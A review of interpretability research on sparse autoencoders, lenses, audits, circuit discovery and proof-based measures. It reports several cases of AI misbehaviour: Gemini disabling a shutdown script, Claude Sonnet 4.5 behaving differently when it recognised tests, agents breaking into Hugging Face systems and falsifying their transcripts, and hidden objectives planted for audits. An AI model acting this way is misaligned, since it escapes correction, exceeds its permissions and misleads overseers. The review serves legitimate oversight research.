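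Google DeepMind's team says directly that progress on full decomposition was slow. This is the team's own judgement of its field, and it isn't based on a measured curve. The team also says that it can't rule out success with more time and money, and that its strongest reason for changing approach is that the new one seems to have more impact.

Google DeepMind also blames its choice of target. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few latents. It now thinks it learned little from this about what autoencoders could do, and would have learned much more by testing them on practical tasks. If so, some of the diminishing returns come from optimising the wrong measure, and the same number of researchers might have got more out of the tool by working on practical tasks from the start.

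One of the team's investigations shows why the team now starts with simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown did, it always complied. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, methods that read the model's internals would have required a lot of resources for a model that large, and the team never needed them.

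The change has critics on both sides. Hendrycks commented on the post that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Another commenter objected that asking every project for a practical benefit would discourage deep science, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had the theory. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that interpretability has high overheads, so if it has to beat methods with lower ones, only the research that wins the comparison will survive, even if it produces no understanding.

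The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. The critics have a point that tests like the one on 113 datasets could miss a tool whose benefits come later. But if a tool never has to pass such a test, researchers can work on it for years without noticing that it doesn't help. The team thinks this is roughly what happened with its own work in 2024.

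Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of detail.

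The reasons differ from Google DeepMind's. Safety teams increasingly need to explain bad behaviour, catch it as it happens and predict how training will affect a model. Models' written reasoning may also be becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Safety teams also need to investigate why AI systems, including Claude, have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

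These are all reasons why interpretability has become more urgent, and none of them is that decomposition had stalled. The update is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect full decomposition to arrive in time to help with current problems, but much weaker evidence that returns on that work had been falling. A team on the verge of fully understanding its models would probably not change course, but one making steady progress towards a goal ten years away might, if it expected dangerous models within two years.

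### Audits and investigations

The negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers chose in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this explains why sparse autoencoders have both failed and succeeded. The autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. Google DeepMind reached much the same view, and cites autoencoders' role in discovering that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place.

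A 2025 auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues tested discovery directly. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. According to a summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, teams succeeded both with and without sparse autoencoders. The team without them could search the training data and write the start of the model's replies. It wrote the opening of a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and the model completed the note. A team with only ordinary API access failed.

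The last team lacked the training data and the ability to write the start of the model's reply, as well as autoencoders, so its failure doesn't show that autoencoders were necessary. People who already knew the answer later compared eight techniques and found that searching the data and examining autoencoder latents worked best. But keyword searches required knowing what to look for, and a real auditor often wouldn't know that.

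Autoencoders were useful in this audit but not essential. They would matter more to an outside auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data. To measure their value properly, researchers would need to give several teams the same access and time but let only some use autoencoders. They would also need to repeat the experiment on larger models to learn whether the advantage grows or shrinks.

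More recently, Shone and Dunlap audited fine-tuned models without a dictionary. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviours that researchers had planted, such as backdoors. They also studied models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only questioned the model could easily miss this. But the comparison requires access to the original model, so it can't find a goal that model already had.

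The best-known success on a production model involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model was behaving well because it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%.

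The 8% isn't a precise measure of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, since subtracting a direction can have side effects and the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. But without this experiment, Anthropic might have believed the 0% from its ordinary tests.

The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025) uses the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods tied to concrete problems. The result counts as a return on research into models' internals, but not on the years of work on sparse autoencoders.

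Real incidents are a harder test of the tools. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 91-page investigation report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found that they had done so, on a small scale, in about 7% of those it evaluated.

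This looks like a situation in which reading activations would help, because the agents had reason to edit their own record. But METR couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The case therefore provides no evidence of how well the tools would have worked, but it does show that their practical value depends on whether companies keep the model available and collect activations in time.

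Lindsey says that Anthropic's team has put significant work into investigating incidents involving Claude, where the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability suits this work, but it is hard to say how much it adds to a careful reading of the transcripts.

In all these uses, finding a problem is much easier to interpret than finding nothing. Henry quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

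### Reading activations as words

Several newer tools skip the dictionary and translate activations into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons, is one of them. The effects of small changes at layer ℓ on the final layer form a grid of numbers called a Jacobian, which the lens averages over many token positions. To read a new activation, a researcher multiplies it by this average and converts the result into token scores. Leaving out normalisation, the calculation is:

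J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Token scores = W_U J_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ and h_final are the activations at layer ℓ and the final layer, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens suggest what the model is representing at layer ℓ. For example, when a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" in the middle layers, even though the model never writes it.

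The lens takes far fewer numbers to store than a dictionary. If the activation vector has 4,000 numbers, the lens's matrix for one layer has 16 million. A sparse autoencoder with a million latents has about 8 billion, since each latent needs one direction for the encoder and one for the decoder. But the lens uses one average matrix, which can't be accurate for every context.

The averaging can also give an effect the wrong sign. Suppose the true effect of one number on another is about 1, and calculations at three positions give 0.9, 1.1 and −5. The average is −1, because the noisy third position outweighs the other two.

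Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried to fix this with the J++ lens. They group similar activations at each layer, calculate a separate Jacobian for each group, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights, so the lens still has one matrix per layer. The weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. They also calculate the Jacobians using a method from another variant, the R-lens, and filter out tokens that appear for no good reason.

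Their evaluations test whether a lens reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, like "Texas" in the Dallas example. The J++ lens revealed these steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. This is quick progress for a tool introduced the same year, but the evaluations only compare lenses with each other. They don't measure whether an auditor with a lens finds more problems than one who only reads the model's outputs. Early work on sparse autoencoders also showed quick improvement on measures of this kind.

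A more ambitious approach is to train a model to describe activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's version, called natural language autoencoders, trains Claude to translate its own activations into text. A sentence can express much more than a list of tokens. However, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that led to it, and that the model writing it may make things up. The second problem is especially serious for monitoring, because an invented description can read as well as an accurate one. The J-lens can also mislead, but it is a fixed calculation that anyone can check.

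### Whether a change of tool counts as progress

Returns on one tool can diminish while the field as a whole keeps improving. In a made-up example, auditors using one tool find 20 of 100 planted goals in its first year, 26 in its second and 28 in its third, then switch to a new tool and find 35. The yearly gain from work on the old tool fell from six goals to two, but the field gained another seven by switching.

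Work on sparse autoencoders is reasonably consistent with diminishing returns in probing. Successive designs barely improved results, and larger dictionaries didn't help much either. The claim is harder to support for auditing, because nobody has run the same audits with each generation of tools.

Whether a replacement counts as progress also depends on whether it is new. Researchers were using linear probes years before sparse autoencoders, and steering with one pair of prompts needs no dictionary. Switching from a complicated method to a simple one that was already available and works better is a valuable correction to where researchers put their effort, but it doesn't improve the methods themselves. The J-lens and the newer work on neurons have a better claim to be new progress, since they let researchers do things they couldn't do before.

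Both laboratories also changed their goals along with their tools. Finding one hidden objective, or showing that a model recognises its tests, takes much less understanding than explaining everything the model does. A field can therefore get better at audits while making little progress on the original goal of full decomposition. Better audits help people who work with today's models, but the change in goals makes no progress on the hardest part of establishing that a model contains no hidden danger.

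## What would count as a real ceiling

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from trying to explain whole models, but neither showed that it can't be done. Slow progress could have several causes, which call for different responses. More compute should help a group that lacks it, but if a group's tool can't represent part of the model, the group should change tools.

### Four kinds of limit

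More compute, data or labour would remove a budget limit. An error that keeps falling along the same curve as the budget grows is a sign of such a limit. If the error stopped falling over a wide range of much larger budgets, something other than the budget would be limiting it.

A tool limit is a limit of one family of tools. It would show up if sparse autoencoders of every size levelled off at some error, while a different kind of tool recovered part of what they missed without needing longer explanations. If tools built on quite different assumptions all missed the same part, the limit would not be specific to autoencoders. The error floors fitted for GPT-4 and Gemma could easily be tool limits, because they describe only sparse autoencoders.

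A description limit would apply to any explanation short enough for a person to read, whichever tool produced it. As Hendrycks and Hiscott argued, some limit of this kind almost certainly holds for whole models. If a model has memorised a million unrelated facts that each take 20 bits to write down, a complete account needs at least 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, which is more than 1,000 pages of plain text. A larger model that has memorised more facts needs a longer account.

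To show that a single behaviour also gets harder to explain with scale, researchers would have to find that its shortest adequate explanation gets longer in larger models, whatever tool they use. One short explanation that lets people predict how a large model responds to new inputs would rule out such a limit for that behaviour.

It is unclear how to measure an explanation's length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations partly by how briefly they can be written, but acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. A ten-line program can be harder for a person to follow than ten pages of familiar examples. A better measure would probably be how well people can predict the model's behavior after studying the explanation for an hour.

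Under a computation limit, a readable explanation exists, but finding it takes more steps than any computer could perform. The best evidence would be a proof that the search time grows exponentially for the kinds of networks that training produces. A fast algorithm that found such explanations for large trained models would refute the claim that this limit exists.

### A slow curve or a floor

It is surprisingly hard to distinguish a budget limit from the others using a narrow range of dictionary sizes. Take two invented error curves, where x is the number of latents divided by 100,000:

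Slow power law: error = 0.40 · x^(−0.10)

Power law with a floor: error = 0.20 · x^(−0.23) + 0.20

| Latents | Slow power law | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 316,000 | 0.357 | 0.353 |
| 1 million | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 10 million | 0.252 | 0.269 |
| 100 million | 0.200 | 0.241 |

Over the tenfold range from 100,000 to 1 million latents, the curves never differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Slight variation between training runs could hide a gap of that size. Over the thousandfold range, the gap grows to 4 points.

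Testing a wide range of dictionary sizes takes a lot of compute, though. Under OpenAI's rule for scaling training with dictionary size, a dictionary 1,000 times larger takes about 90,000 times the compute. Researchers could use less compute by starting with very small dictionaries, but those may not follow the same curve as large ones.

The three dictionary sizes that Zaher and colleagues required for fitting a floor are barely enough. With the number of active latents fixed, the equation has three unknowns, so it can usually pass exactly through three points, leaving no data to check the fit. Five sizes, each trained several times, would give the floor a meaningful margin of error. If the best estimate of the floor is 20% but anything from 2% to 27% fits the data, the error might still almost disappear with larger dictionaries.

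### A test that could find a ceiling

A convincing test would use at least four models of different sizes from one family, all trained on the same data. The researchers would state in advance how the tool's compute budget grows with model size. They might use 1% of each model's training compute to explain it, and train several smaller dictionaries to fit a scaling curve. This rule matters because a fixed budget makes larger models look harder to explain, while a very large one could hide a real decline.

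Researchers would then run a second kind of tool on the same models, allowing both tools the same number of parts per explanation. They would also run both tools on randomly initialised versions of each model and subtract those scores, because untrained networks can score well.

Finally, researchers would measure whether the tools help in practice. They could train the same 20 hidden behaviours into every model and ask auditors who haven't been told what the behaviours are to find them, with and without the tools.

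Suppose the autoencoders' floor rises from 10% in the smallest model to 25% in the largest, but the second tool recovers most of the difference and the auditors find 15 of the 20 behaviours in every model. That ceiling would be specific to autoencoders and would make little practical difference. The evidence for a ceiling that matters would be much stronger if both tools levelled off and the auditors' count fell from 15 to 6 as models grew. A floor that stayed at 20% in every model would also be a limit, but it wouldn't mean that larger models are harder to explain.

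OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 family comes closest to this design, but it covers only one kind of tool, and it gives a fitted floor and a measure of lost compute only for GPT-4.

### Circuits that are hard to find

Theoretical work is most informative about the computation limit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how the time needed to find a circuit grows with network size. They studied standalone MLPs and treated a circuit as a set of neurons.

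One problem is to find, for a given network and input, a circuit of at most a given number u of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but trying every possible circuit is hopeless, because even 300 neurons have about 10^90 subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input appears to make the problem even harder. The problem generally stays hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Searches for a small set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output are hard in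 the same way.

These worst-case results show that finding circuits is hard in some networks, and the proofs translate other hard problems into circuit searches. Networks trained on text may be much easier. Satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false values that make a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet software often solves large practical cases. The single-input circuit problem can be translated into satisfiability, so researchers could try the same software on it.

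Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic. They accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't match the model. This is fairly weak evidence that the problem is hard on real models, since the methods themselves might be poor.

Researchers can also settle for a working circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Adolfi and colleagues show that such a circuit is easy to find. One way is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The resulting circuit works, and the restored neuron is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron.

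However, the rest of the circuit may contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think the common automated search, which deletes connections one at a time, does something similar. This would explain why its circuits are often larger than necessary and vary with the settings. So researchers may still find a circuit despite the difficulty of the search, but that circuit may take longer to read.

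### Understanding measured by proofs

A person who understands a model should be able to prove things about it without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

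They worked out that the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number for each increase of one in its size, then copies the number it attends to. They used this explanation to write proofs that the model's accuracy is at least some value:

| Proof | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
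| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but combine its parts more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The longest proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. The shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases and assume the worst about everything it leaves out, so they usually guarantee a lower accuracy. The model's actual accuracy is the same in every row, and the difference between it and the guaranteed accuracy is what the proof can't account for.

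The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length but give very different guarantees. The better proof separates the average effect of one part of the model from small variations around it, so it relies less on worst-case assumptions. So among proofs of the same length, a higher guarantee indicates a better account of the model. When Gross and colleagues compared the 151 models, they also found that proofs of the same kind gave higher guarantees for models whose weights more closely matched the simplified explanation.

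Proof length could in principle measure the description limit. If the shortest proof of a useful guarantee grew much faster than the model, explanation would be getting harder in a precise sense. For now, worst-case assumptions make the proofs useless on realistic models, so nobody can measure that growth.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from a single set of latents. The largest possible error at layer ℓ, ε_ℓ, satisfies:

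ε_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ · ε_(ℓ−1) + δ_ℓ

K_ℓ is the largest factor by which layer ℓ can magnify an existing error, and δ_ℓ is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer can double existing errors and adds 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer and about 41 after twelve. The real errors might mostly cancel, but a proof that relies on this has to include a reason why they do, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short one.

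A limit on proofs therefore need not be a limit on understanding. An engineer can have good reason to expect small errors to cancel without being able to prove that they always do.

The crosscoder study removes one obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand, by showing how to construct a proof from any crosscoder in principle. The resulting bounds are not useful for a whole model, but they give some information about a single MLP layer.

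It also found a trade-off that doesn't seem to worsen with scale. In a language model with 33 million parameters, an extra training term raised the strongest latent's share of each neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The trade-off looked very similar across Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified the explanation tool instead of the model's accuracy. They calculated an upper bound on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it imitates when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, both the bound and the largest error they could actually produce were higher in later layers, so the proof method alone doesn't explain the rise.

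They then retrained one of OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders to lower this bound. The bound fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer active latents. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the autoencoder was trained. Their software can't yet handle a whole model, even one as small as GPT-2, so they certify each layer separately.

### Several explanations of one behaviour

Several explanations may also get a perfect score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them.

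Intervening on single nodes rules out the two smaller circuits. If the input is 1 and A is set to 0, the real network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only B. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test, so some of the ambiguity comes from testing explanations too weakly.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some small networks and found that several could meet the field's usual standards at once. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended this to GPT-2, using the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections.

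The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each scored 100% with all connections outside it set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, though random sets of these sizes would share about half as many, roughly 46.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits support the task during normal operation, but one of their own results makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second circuit remained. The 96 connections the circuits share may be important, or the rest of the model may interfere. The search also selects for accuracy among more than 30,000 connections, so it could assemble a circuit that works in isolation but that the model doesn't normally rely on.

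They also argue that alternatives should become more common with scale, because the number of possible circuits grows very quickly with a model's depth and width. If so, it would be easier to find an explanation that works in a larger model, but harder to know whether it is the only one.

In Cammarata's essay, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026) built on this demonstration in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in each model and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". This usually changed the answer in the same way.

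Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all, whereas forty neurons would have about a trillion. The smallest subset that changed the Lion King answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across similar questions, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

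These alternatives were more common when the model was unsure (13 of 15 low-confidence cases, compared with 4 of 13 high-confidence ones), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. If larger models are more confident on the same questions, their explanations might be less ambiguous, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues expect. Nobody has tested either prediction across a wide range of model sizes.

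Finding several circuits for one task is a problem only if they do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using words of different rarity. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most of them kept at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. The differences between these circuits therefore came mostly from the search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) checked its own circuits in a similar way and found that they were not interchangeable.

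Separately trained networks can solve the same task through different internal mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation of one model may therefore not fit another that behaves identically.

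This limits what a good score proves, but it doesn't put a ceiling on how well an explanation can score. For example, disabling one circuit for a dangerous behaviour may not remove the behaviour if a second circuit can also produce it.

### Models trained to be readable

If larger models are inevitably harder to understand, changing how developers train them shouldn't help much. Guide Labs, a company that sells models designed to be interpretable, reports that it does. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes language models trained with labels for more than 33,000 human concepts. Just before the output, a concept module splits the model's activation vector h into three parts:

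h = k + u + ε

Here k contains the labelled concepts, u contains concepts the model discovered during training, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

The study measured how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts, how well it separates them from the discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how closely the concepts' effects match their names. All four scores improved as training compute increased by three orders of magnitude. Increasing model size mainly improved detection and separation, while adding training data mainly brought the concepts' effects closer to their names. Curves fitted to small models predicted three of the scores for an 8-billion-parameter model fairly closely, and the fourth was better than predicted.

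*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that making models interpretable reduced their performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as compute grew. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

This is good evidence that at least one kind of readability can improve with scale. But the four scores measure the concept module, which was explicitly trained to do what they measure. The module sits after the main body of the transformer, so the exact calculation shows how concepts lead to tokens, but not how the transformer produced the concepts. The concept module could identify "medicine" and "danger" correctly while the reasoning behind them remained as opaque as in any other model.

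If results like these hold for much larger models, they would suggest that any ceiling comes from trying to explain a model after ordinary training. They wouldn't make post-hoc methods any better on the models most people use. Guide Labs also trained ordinary models at matching sizes, so researchers could run the same sparse autoencoders on both kinds of model and check whether training for readability also makes the rest of the network easier to explain.
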